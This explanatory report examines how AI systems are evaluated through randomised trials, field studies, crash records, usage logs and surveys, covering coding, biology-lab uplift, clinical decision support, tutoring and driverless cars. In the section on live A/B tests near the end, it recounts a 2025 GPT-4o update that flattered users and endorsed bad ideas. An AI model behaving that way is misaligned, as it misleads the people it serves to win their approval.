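METR thinks AI probably speeds up these developers more than it did in early 2025, and that its estimates of the speedup are likely too low. But it considers the trial very weak evidence of the size of the increase. Assigning each developer to work either with or without AI, instead of assigning each task, would stop developers from withholding tasks, though even fewer might agree to join.

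### Novices in a biology laboratory

AI developers and governments also use uplift studies to assess how dangerous a model is. If a model can answer difficult questions about viruses, it might help an untrained person do harmful laboratory work. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. The research organisation Active Site tested whether that kind of knowledge helps beginners in a real laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) published the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

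The trial had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. They all received safety training and a four-hour introduction to using language models. Then 77 of them, chosen at random, got access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. Both groups worked without guidance on five tasks in up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The staff who assessed the work didn't know which group it came from. The main measure was the share of people who completed all three core tasks.

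| Share completing the three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The forecasters expected about 21 of the 77 people in the AI group (27%) to finish, and four (5%) did. Chance can't plausibly explain that shortfall, because the 95% Wilson interval for the group's finishing rate runs from 2% to 13%. The comparison between the two groups is much less certain. The AI group's rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the ratio of 2.25 that the forecasters had expected. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

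Measures of partial progress favoured the AI group. It had the higher success rate in four of the five tasks, including one core task that most people completed (68.8% against 55.3%, $p = 0.059$). The researchers also divided the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group reached that step. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that the AI group's success rate on a typical task was 1.42 times the other group's, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

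Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference on that core task was statistically significant (79.7% against 62.5%). But attendance could depend on how the work was going, so random assignment protects this comparison less well against bias.

Participants with AI sent it 23 messages a day on average, but those who used it more did no better on the task that most people completed. Forty per cent never uploaded a picture, although a photograph could have helped the model identify what had gone wrong. The models often gave wrong answers about some of the work, and beginners would find these hard to spot. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. The METR developers, by contrast, still believed that AI helped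 them after weeks of using it.

A second experiment suggests that the physical work in the laboratory trial made a large difference. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems that they could solve entirely on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. The tasks and measures differ too much for a direct comparison with the laboratory trial, but here the novices were able to use much of the models' knowledge. The models alone still often did better than the novices who used them, as in the Oxford study.

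Active Site's trial didn't require participants to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one continuous project. Its researchers warn against using the results to estimate the worst case, because novices may get better at using models and other people may build tools on top of those models. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI companies, helped fund the trial and had a seat on the trial's advisory board. The funders had no authority over the design, and the researchers registered the main outcome before the trial and the analysis plan before they knew who was in which group.

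### Findings about old models and findings about method

All the success rates and time savings in these trials are for models from 2024 and 2025. Oxford's figures of 94.9% and 34.5% are for GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, and METR measured the 19% slowdown in developers using Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. METR's follow-up casts doubt on whether the slowdown applies to later tools. No one seems to have repeated the Oxford or Active Site trials with 2026 models.

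*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) gave written cases to six models, including GPT-5.3 Instant, and asked how urgently each patient needed care. The models were right 81.8% of the time when the cases were structured like exam questions and 78.7% when the same cases read like a patient's message. Informal wording alone therefore reduced the models' accuracy only slightly.

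Missing information reduced the models' accuracy more. GPT-5.3 Instant's accuracy was 65.8% when the patient-style messages contained only symptoms, against 82.5% when they included objective findings such as test results. Across the six models, errors on symptoms-only messages tended slightly towards underestimating the urgency. The first of the two losses in Oxford could therefore persist with newer models, unless the models ask for what is missing. The study didn't test the second, because no patient had to act on the replies.

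Developers can do worse work with recent agents too. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) compared work by robotics developers with and without coding agents on two days in industry. The solutions written with agents were worse in functionality, readability and code quality. By the second day, the gap had narrowed for readability and quality but mostly remained for functionality. The researchers attribute much of the gap to inexperience with agents and expect it to change with training, though two days is too short to show by how much.

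The lessons about method apply whichever model was tested. An exam that gives the model all the facts can't show whether users will provide them, however good the model is. Because the developers' earlier belief was mistaken, the very large time savings that some of them now report may be real but need checking against measured times. Once people depend on a tool, researchers will struggle to recruit those it helps most for a trial that takes it away.

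Trials are also slow compared with the pace of model releases. Four new leading models came out while Active Site's trial was running, and its participants got GPT-5 only 15 days before the end, so the result applies to a changing mix of models. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR, proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the benchmarks that developers can run on every release. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the author's figure of $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark. Staff were harder to find than money, since the work took four people more than a year.

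## Trials that measure what happens to people

The volunteers in the Oxford medical-advice trial weren't ill, so the advice they got couldn't make them better or worse. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, has tested an AI tool during real patients' visits. Most of these patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and an internship but often has no specialist to ask.

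The tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the patient's record while the officer fills it in. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell offers advice that the officer can open or ignore. A red pop-up warns of a serious problem, and the officer must acknowledge the warning but can overrule it. Researchers have measured the quality of the tool's advice, the quality of the officers' work and what happened to the patients. Few AI products have results for all three. The *AI Evidence Playbook* (2026) from J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials, describes completed studies of AI's effects on people as "still scarce".

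### What doctors saw in the notes

In early 2025 Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on 39,849 visits to 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without it, though the two groups in its tables add up to 39,579. The tool also ran silently for the comparison group, so the researchers knew which alerts those clinicians would have seen.

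A panel of 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They scored four parts of each visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. Korom and colleagues also give the number of visits needed to avoid one error. For diagnosis the number is 18.1, so the error rate fell by 1/18.1, or 5.5 percentage points. The last two columns below come from the same calculation.

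| Part of the visit | Relative fall in errors | Error rate without the tool | Error rate with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% | 28% | 19% |
| Tests | 10% | 35% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 13% | 57% | 49% |

These are process measures, because the doctors judged how well clinicians had worked, using only the clinicians' notes. By the end of the study, a typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it, so part of the improvement may come from longer notes rather than better care. A clinician who asked about a symptom but didn't record the answer would get a lower score for the same care.

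Two doctors who read the same note often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Their agreement was between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Random disagreement tends to hide real differences between the groups, but the doctors could also have produced a false difference if they shared a preference for fuller notes. GPT-4.1's ratings of the notes showed a 21.5% fall in treatment errors, compared with 12.7% in the doctors' ratings. Korom and colleagues suggest that this may be because AI Consult is also a language model that assesses notes, so clinicians who respond to it may write notes that such models rate highly. OpenAI funded the study, selected the doctors and took part in the analysis.

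Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visits, and fewer than 40% responded. Of those who did, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be chance. Patients' behaviour can be a misleading measure. Patients were less likely to seek care elsewhere when the doctors thought their medicines were inappropriate (7.9%) than when they thought them appropriate (12.3%). Korom and colleagues think that patients were responding to whether they got the medicine they felt they needed.

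### The same care plans, judged with and without the patient

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested how much can be learned from ratings of notes. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, health workers wrote a care plan for each patient and revised it after reading a language model's feedback. A doctor then examined and treated the patient, and later rated both versions of the plan without being told which was which. Three academic doctors also rated the plans for 59 of the patients, working only from the records.

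For 59 patients, the academic doctors judged that the model's feedback cut the share of plans with any error by 16 percentage points. The doctors who had examined those patients found a fall of 4 points, which was not statistically significant, and a fall of 1 point across all the patients whose plans they rated blind. After the model's feedback, health workers added 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary tract infections, but only one test of each kind came back positive. The health workers still said that the model had helped them provide better care in 95% of cases.

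The academic doctors may have been right. They had more training, and much of the disagreement concerned patients with high blood pressure, for whom the academics expected more benefit from the extra treatment. Abaluck and colleagues chose the 59 cases because the first ratings showed serious harm or a large change, so the cases aren't typical. But both groups of doctors rated the same plans, and an evaluator who had hired only the academics would have reported a clear success.

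### Following patients for 14 days

Four days after Penda's first study ended, a trial began at 16 of its clinics with patients' health as the main outcome. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues reported the results in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). They randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to use AI Consult and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients. This is a cluster-randomised trial, which assigns whole groups (here, all the patients of one officer) rather than individual patients. If an officer used the tool for only some patients, they might apply what they learned from it when treating the others.

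The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. It included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned hospital or emergency care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients after 3 and 14 days, and two members of a panel of six Kenyan family doctors then reviewed each reported event. Neither the assistants nor the doctors knew which group a patient was in. The outcome mostly measures what happened to patients, although an inappropriate prescription is a fault in the care and may not harm anyone.

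Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure with the tool were 0.77 times the odds without it, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 1.08. The interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, so the result isn't statistically significant.

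### How the adjustment reversed the direction

The raw numbers slightly favour the group without the tool:

$$\frac{102/4591}{94/4560} \approx 1.08$$

The adjusted ratio of 0.77 favours the tool. This ratio and the raw totals can both be correct because the two groups drew different proportions of their patients from each clinic. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group but only 8.6% of those in the other group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 1.9% and 13%. If treatment fails more often at Zimmerman for reasons unrelated to the tool, such as sicker patients, the AI group will look worse in the raw totals.

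The patient numbers in this example are real, but the failure rates are invented because the trial's report doesn't give them for each clinic. Suppose the tool cuts failures by a quarter at both clinics, from 4% to 3% at Zimmerman and from 1% to 0.75% at Pipeline.

| Clinic | Expected failures without the tool | Expected failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Zimmerman | 16.0 of 401 (4%) | 32.6 of 1,088 (3%) |
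| Pipeline | 5.9 of 585 (1%) | 0.7 of 90 (0.75%) |
| Both together | 21.9 of 986 (2.2%) | 33.3 of 1,178 (2.8%) |

Patients do better with the tool at each clinic, but the combined figures make it look harmful. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Agweyu and colleagues dealt with the imbalance by fitting a mixed model, the kind that NIST recommends for benchmarks:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta x + u_{\text{clinic}} + v_{\text{officer}}$$

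where $p$ is a patient's chance of treatment failure and $x$ is 1 if the officer had the tool and 0 otherwise. The term $u$ allows for clinics with more failures than others, so the estimate depends mainly on comparisons between patients at the same clinic. The term $v$ allows for differences between officers, so one officer's patients don't count as independent. The adjusted odds ratio is $e^{\beta}$.

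Without each clinic's failure rates, readers can't check how much of the shift came from clinics and how much from officers. The adjustment was part of the trial's main analysis, though, not a later addition. When the researchers also adjusted for factors such as patients' age and diagnosis, the ratio was 0.72 (interval 0.50 to 1.03).

The estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. The researchers also lost contact with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the other group. These were a tiny share of the patients, but the difference of 32 could affect the result because each group had only about a hundred failures.

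### Better plans and half-followed advice

The panel also read notes from 2,000 of the visits. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis, 1.71 times for the treatment plan and 1.68 times for the completeness of the note. So the 2025 finding held up with different judges and a different funder, the Gates Foundation.

More specific measures of care didn't improve. Officers with the tool prescribed antibiotics to 76% of patients with a high fever, compared with 79% for officers without it, and newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults they checked, compared with 5.5%. Neither difference was significant, and some of these subgroups were small. Spending on antibiotics fell by $0.15 per patient, more than the $0.04 it cost to run the model, but the researchers hadn't planned that comparison.

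To check safety, the panel reviewed the advice behind 1,000 red alerts. They rated 92% of it as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified in 72% of cases. The trial had 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, and independent reviewers linked none of them to the tool. Agweyu and colleagues warn that the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

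Getting officers to follow more of the advice wouldn't necessarily be an improvement. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), by many of the same researchers, reviewed 1,469 uses of the tool's first version, which officers had to open with a button. The advice agreed fully or mostly with local guidelines in 99% of cases, but 115 replies (7.8%) also contained a potentially harmful recommendation, most often an inappropriate medicine. Officers made no changes in response to the tool in 62% of all cases, yet they appeared to adopt 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations at least in part, so they weren't reliably filtering out the bad advice. The reviewers found no patient who came to harm as a result.

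### Explaining the missing benefit

The simplest explanation is that the tool doesn't prevent treatment failures. The results are consistent with this, since the interval for the difference runs from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. They fit a modest benefit better, because the best estimate is five fewer. They are evidence against a very large benefit. The trial was designed to detect a drop in failures from 2% to 1%, which would be an odds ratio of 0.50, just outside the interval for the odds ratio.

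The failure rate without the tool was 2.0%, exactly what Agweyu and colleagues had assumed in their plan, although they say that failures were rarer than they had anticipated. The plan's weak point was its assumption that an advice tool might prevent half of all failures.

The 2025 study's results allow a more realistic estimate. Its doctors found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool, while treatment failed for only 2% of the trial's comparison patients. Even if every failure came from such an error, only about one in 28 errors led to a failure. The tool reduced treatment errors by 13%. If those errors were as dangerous as the rest, it would prevent at most 13% of failures, or two or three per 1,000 patients. The benefit could be larger if the red alerts catch the most dangerous mistakes. The trial was far too small to detect a difference of two or three failures per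 1,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, estimates that a trial would need about 139,000 people, according to Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026).

One reason errors so rarely lead to failures is that many patients get better whatever the officer does. About 60% of the trial's patients had fevers or infections. Alastair Denniston, another of the researchers, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that much of primary care deals with "self-limiting" conditions, so even meaningfully better reasoning may change outcomes only slightly.

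Two weeks of follow-up may also be too short to reveal a missed diagnosis. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told the radio network NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold until a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. If she had sent him home and the cold had cleared up, a 14-day follow-up might well have recorded a success.

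Some of the benefit may also have been lost because officers didn't act on the advice. In the first month of the 2025 study, clinicians with the tool left red alerts unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, almost as often as colleagues whose alerts were recorded but not shown. Penda then coached the clinicians with the tool, told each one how they compared with their peers and made the tool more reliable. Their rate of unresolved alerts fell to about 20%, and the reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% to 13%. The 2026 trial added no incentives because it was designed to measure the effect of ordinary use.

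This can't be the whole explanation, since the officers' notes and plans did improve. It would also be hard to test with the trial's data. Officers may follow advice more often when a patient looks seriously ill, so comparing patients whose officers did and didn't follow it would mix the effect of the advice with the severity of the illness.

The comparison group may also have benefited from the tool. Penda's clinics had offered the first version in 2024, and some officers in the comparison group had probably used the second version in early 2025. Korom and colleagues found that clinicians with the tool learned to avoid mistakes before any alert appeared. If officers in the comparison group still remembered such lessons, the trial would underestimate how much the tool helps clinicians who have never used it.

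I think the most convincing explanation is that there were few events and the illnesses were mild, because we would then expect a small benefit even if the tool works as the notes suggest. But that expectation relies on the notes, and the Nigerian study is a reason to doubt that better notes always mean better care.

### When help with practice doesn't become learning

Students can get better results while using AI and still end up worse off. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2025) reports a trial that tested this at a large secondary school in Turkey. The trial took place in autumn 2023 and covered nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Over four 90-minute maths sessions, some students practised with an ordinary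 version of ChatGPT, some with a version that gave hints but withheld the answer, and some with neither. They all then took a test without AI.

| Group | Practice problems solved, compared with no AI | Later test without AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ChatGPT | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Version that gave hints | 127% more | About the same |

These figures come from KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. A survey of similar trials, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), reports a loss of 0.19 standard deviations for ordinary ChatGPT. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student who used it would rank at about the 42nd percentile of the students without AI. The loss for the hint version was only 0.01.

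The practice score measures how well a student does with a chatbot's help, and the later test measures what the student has learned. Students who copy answers raise their practice scores without doing the work that would raise their test scores. Hints avoided the harm, but students who received them showed no extra learning on the test, even though their practice scores rose by 127%. An education company that judged the two chatbots by practice problems solved would have concluded that both were excellent.

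In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), researchers encouraged instructors to build whatever AI tools they thought would help their own students. The trial covered 7,200 students over three semesters. The tools improved results in supervised, in-person exams, where students couldn't use AI. Because instructors could build different tools, the result is better evidence for letting them design the tools than for any particular design.

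*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a smaller trial that compared LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, with human tutors. It involved 165 students at five UK secondary schools. Those who had help from LearnLM went on to solve 66.2% of new problems on later topics, against 60.7% for those with human tutors alone. Google's LearnLM team ran the trial with the maths platform Eedi, and they call it exploratory. The comparison suggests that the model can at least match a human tutor, but it doesn't show how much students learned from either.

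### What a null result leaves open

The Penda trial and the hint version in Turkey both produced null results, meaning the researchers couldn't distinguish the effect from zero. A null result is evidence that two groups did equally well only if the interval excludes every difference that would matter. The Penda interval includes a reduction of 13 treatment failures per 1,000 patients, which would be more than half of all failures.

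Researchers who want to show that two methods work equally well have to say in advance how large a difference they would ignore. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students preparing for the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate courses, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor. It set the limit at 0.25 standard deviations of the students' learning gains, and the AI and human tutors' results were equivalent by that standard. That limit is fairly generous. The harm that ordinary ChatGPT did in Turkey was 0.19 standard deviations of test scores, which isn't quite the same unit but suggests that a difference worth worrying about could fall within the limit.

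A null result also doesn't settle whether to use a tool. AI Consult costs about $40 per 1,000 patients to run, so if it prevents five failures among them, avoiding each one costs $8, not counting staff time and software. If it prevents none, the clinics still get fuller notes and possibly cheaper prescriptions. A clinic could reasonably adopt it on that basis and keep watching for harm, but the null result wouldn't justify telling patients that the tool will make them better.

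## Records and surveys from systems in use

Penda's trial followed 9,691 patients and was still too small to rule out rare harms. Once a system is in daily use, its records can cover far more people. But nobody assigned those people to use the system or do without it, so evaluators have to build a comparison from other data.

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has enough records to compare its cars' injury crashes with those of human drivers. By June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around five US cities. They had been in about 182 injury crashes, or 0.67 per million miles, which is 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 per million miles for human drivers in the same areas.

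### How Waymo builds the comparison

An injury crash is one in which anyone inside or outside a Waymo vehicle is reported hurt, whoever was at fault. Waymo must report these crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Crashes in which nothing touches the Waymo vehicle don't count, even if the vehicle may have contributed to them, because police records also leave out vehicles that weren't touched.

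The human crash rate comes from police records and official estimates of miles driven, and it has to use the same unit as Waymo's rate. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash per 200 miles, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Waymo counts crashed vehicles. US crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so an evaluator who mixed up the two units would make Waymo look almost twice as bad as it is.

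Waymo limits the human data to passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. It then makes two adjustments:

$$\text{human rate} = \frac{1}{1-u}\sum_j w_j r_j$$

Here $r_j$ is the rate of police-reported injury crashes in area $j$, $w_j$ is the share of Waymo's miles in that area, and $u$ is the share of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. The weights matter because busy districts have more crashes per mile. NHTSA estimates $u$ at 32%, so adjusting for under-reporting raises the human rate by almost half. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo would have 74% fewer crashes instead of 82% fewer. Waymo concedes that under-reporting may differ between cities and that it can't easily put an error margin on the national estimate. Crashes that set off an airbag provide a check because their human rate isn't adjusted for under-reporting, and Waymo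 had 82% fewer of those too.

| Area | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human injury crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |

San Francisco accounts for 30% of the miles but 54% of the injury crashes expected from human drivers, so the overall figure depends heavily on the human crash rate there. Without San Francisco, the reduction would be about 73%.

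### Outside checks and criticism

*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. The study covered about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024 and found 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

The reduction was 68% for all crashes that a person would typically report to the police. IIHS researchers had to judge which crashes those were, and they put 22% of 736 reported crashes from several companies in that group, including 64 that involved driverless Waymos. With a looser standard that counted twice as many, the reduction would have been 36%.

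On this measure, Waymo's rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's figure of a 90% reduction in San Francisco covers only injuries and includes later miles, so both figures could be right. Still, an independent count of injuries would be most valuable in San Francisco.

The study isn't fully independent, because it uses Waymo's crash reports and the mileage that Waymo chooses to publish. Other companies don't publish their mileage, so *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead of crash rates. Its results are consistent with Waymo's, but they can't show how often any company's cars crash.

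*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that dividing crashes by miles doesn't make a comparison fair, since the result also depends on geography, operating conditions and how researchers construct the human rate. Waymo can't yet adjust for the time of day, for example, although human drivers crash more per mile late at night. If its taxis do more of their driving at night than other cars do, the human rate is too low and the 82% figure understates Waymo's advantage, while the figure overstates it if they do less.

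The result could also depend on which human drivers are used for comparison. The average includes drunk drivers and old cars, so a sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. An insurance study that Waymo cites found that its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than all drivers and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, so newer cars explain little of the gap. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used human ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco as one of its comparisons. Waymo's crash rate was below the human benchmark, but the rate for Cruise, a rival company, was well above it, so Waymo's record is little guide to the safety of other driverless cars.

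### How many miles it takes to count rare injuries

If human drivers have $\lambda$ crashes of some kind per mile, a fleet that is no safer has a chance of $e^{-\lambda m}$ of driving $m$ miles without one. That chance falls to 5% when

$$m = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}$$

A fleet therefore needs at least this many miles to show that it is safer than human drivers, even if it has no crashes, and more if it has any.

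| Event | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed without a single event |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million |

The last row uses the US death rate that *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* cites from *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock. They concluded that test driving alone couldn't demonstrate safety before a launch, because existing fleets would need tens or even hundreds of years to drive the required distance.

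Waymo has now driven almost 275 million miles but still doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths. At the rate in the table, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over that distance. If Waymo's cars had been in one fatal crash, the 95% interval for the expected number would run from nearly zero to 5.6, so the result would be compatible with the human rate.

The evidence on serious injuries is stronger. Waymo's figures imply three crashes with a serious injury or a death, against 58 expected from human drivers, a reduction of 95%. If we treat the human rate as exact, the interval for that reduction is about 85% to 99%. But Waymo confirms these injuries from police reports and marks a crash as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. Three more crashes with a serious injury or a death would lower the reduction to 90%.

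The interval for injuries of any kind is already narrow, at roughly 79% to 85%. More miles will narrow it further, but they won't correct a mistake in the human rate.

### What the average missed on freeways

California banned Waymo from its freeways on 11 November 2026. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars had entered a construction closure near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways nationwide and issued two recalls. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that each recall appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. The first recall followed eleven incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November, and Waymo was still working on a permanent fix at the end of November.

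No one could have predicted this from the 82% figure, which covers only surface streets because Waymo has too few freeway miles for a comparison. The eleven incidents also caused no collisions or injuries. Even if the figure had covered freeways and one of those cars had killed a construction worker, the total would have risen from 182 injury crashes to 183, and the rate would still have rounded to 0.67 injury crashes per million miles.

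Waymo also pools miles from every version of its software to get enough data, so a fault in the latest version barely affects the average. Yet such a fault can affect thousands of cars at once, unlike one person's bad habit. Faults can also return after a repair. Waymo had already recalled cars for driving into freeway construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Regulators are also investigating whether a software update failed to stop the cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the update, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

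The second recall concerned intersections where police direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo vehicle obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Waymo had finished updating the software before it filed the recall.

Incident reports can reveal faults that averages hide, but on their own they don't show whether a system does worse than people. Waymo's eleven incursions into closed freeway lanes are enough to show a fault that needs fixing. They don't show whether Waymo is more dangerous than human drivers on freeways, because nobody has counted how often people enter closed lanes over the same distance.

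### A staged rollout in customer support

Employers often introduce a tool to one group of workers at a time, and those still waiting can serve as a comparison group. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, used such a rollout to study 5,172 customer-support workers at a software company. During text chats with customers, the tool suggested replies that the worker could use or ignore.

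Suppose a worker resolves 2.0 issues an hour before getting the tool and 2.5 afterwards, while a colleague who is still waiting goes from 1.8 to 1.9 over the same months. The first worker gained 0.5, but 0.1 of that probably had nothing to do with the tool, so the estimated effect is 0.4. Economists call this a difference-in-differences estimate. With many workers and months, they fit

$$y_{it} = \alpha_i + \delta_t + \beta D_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

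where $y_{it}$ is worker $i$'s output in month $t$, and $D_{it}$ is 1 once the worker has the tool and 0 before. The term $\alpha_i$ absorbs lasting differences between workers, $\delta_t$ absorbs changes that affect everyone in a given month, $\varepsilon_{it}$ is what remains unexplained, and $\beta$ is the effect of the tool.

The estimate is causal only if both groups would have improved at the same pace without the tool. If managers had given it first to people who were already improving fast, $\beta$ would be too high. Researchers can check whether the groups were improving at different rates before the tool arrived, but even if the rates matched then, they might have diverged later without the tool.

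With the tool, workers resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled workers gained the most, in both speed and quality, and their gain in issues per hour was 34% in the study's 2023 draft. The most skilled and experienced workers got slightly faster but did slightly worse work. A company that tried the tool only on its best staff might have decided not to buy it. The rollout began before ChatGPT existed, so the 15% is a poor guide to current models.

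### Usage logs and live A/B tests

A usage log records what people typed, what the system replied and what they did next. It covers every user and costs little to collect. But as Gothelf concedes, behaviour alone doesn't show whether a reply was valuable. The clinic's log would contain the same entries for good and bad visits.

| What the nurse does | If the advice helped | If it failed | A record that could help tell them apart |
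|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves after one reply | She has her answer and calls the doctor | She gives up and guesses | Referrals made in the next hour |
| Rephrases the question | She adds the blood pressure reading the tool asked for | The tool misunderstood her | Whether the new message contains new facts |
| Asks again | She checks the dose before giving the drug | The first answer contradicted the guideline | What she finally prescribed |

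An A/B test assigns people at random, so it can show that a new version caused a change in behaviour, but the change can be as ambiguous as the entries in the log. The test also needs many users. To detect a rise from 40% to 42% in the share of users who return, with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, a company needs about 9,500 people per version, which is far more than the number of nurses in a single clinic.

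Offline scores, which developers compute before a release, can disagree with the results of live A/B tests. *150 Successful Machine Learning Models* (Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez, 2019) compares how much new models at the travel site Booking.com improved on the old ones offline with how much they improved a business measure in live tests. The correlation was −0.1, with a 90% interval from −0.45 to 0.27, so a better offline score did not predict a better live result. One explanation the paper gives is that a model that predicts clicks can succeed by recommending hotels very similar to the one on the screen. People click on them all to compare, and the extra choice then makes them less likely to book. These were prediction models, not chatbots, but a chatbot developer who counts messages could also mistake more activity for a better outcome.

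A live test can mislead in the same direction as offline scores. For example, an A/B test of what users like will favour flattery if users like being flattered. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed bad ideas, and began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that offline evaluations had looked good and that users in a small A/B test had seemed to like the model. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluations and the A/B test.

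### What users and firms report

Surveys can measure things that logs don't record, such as whether people trust the answers. In Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey*, 46% of developers distrusted the accuracy of AI tools and 33% trusted it. Two thirds complained of answers that were almost right. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, recruited most of the more than 49,000 respondents through its own channels. Developers who now ask a chatbot instead of visiting the site were probably less likely to take part, and recruiting more people the same way would not fix this.

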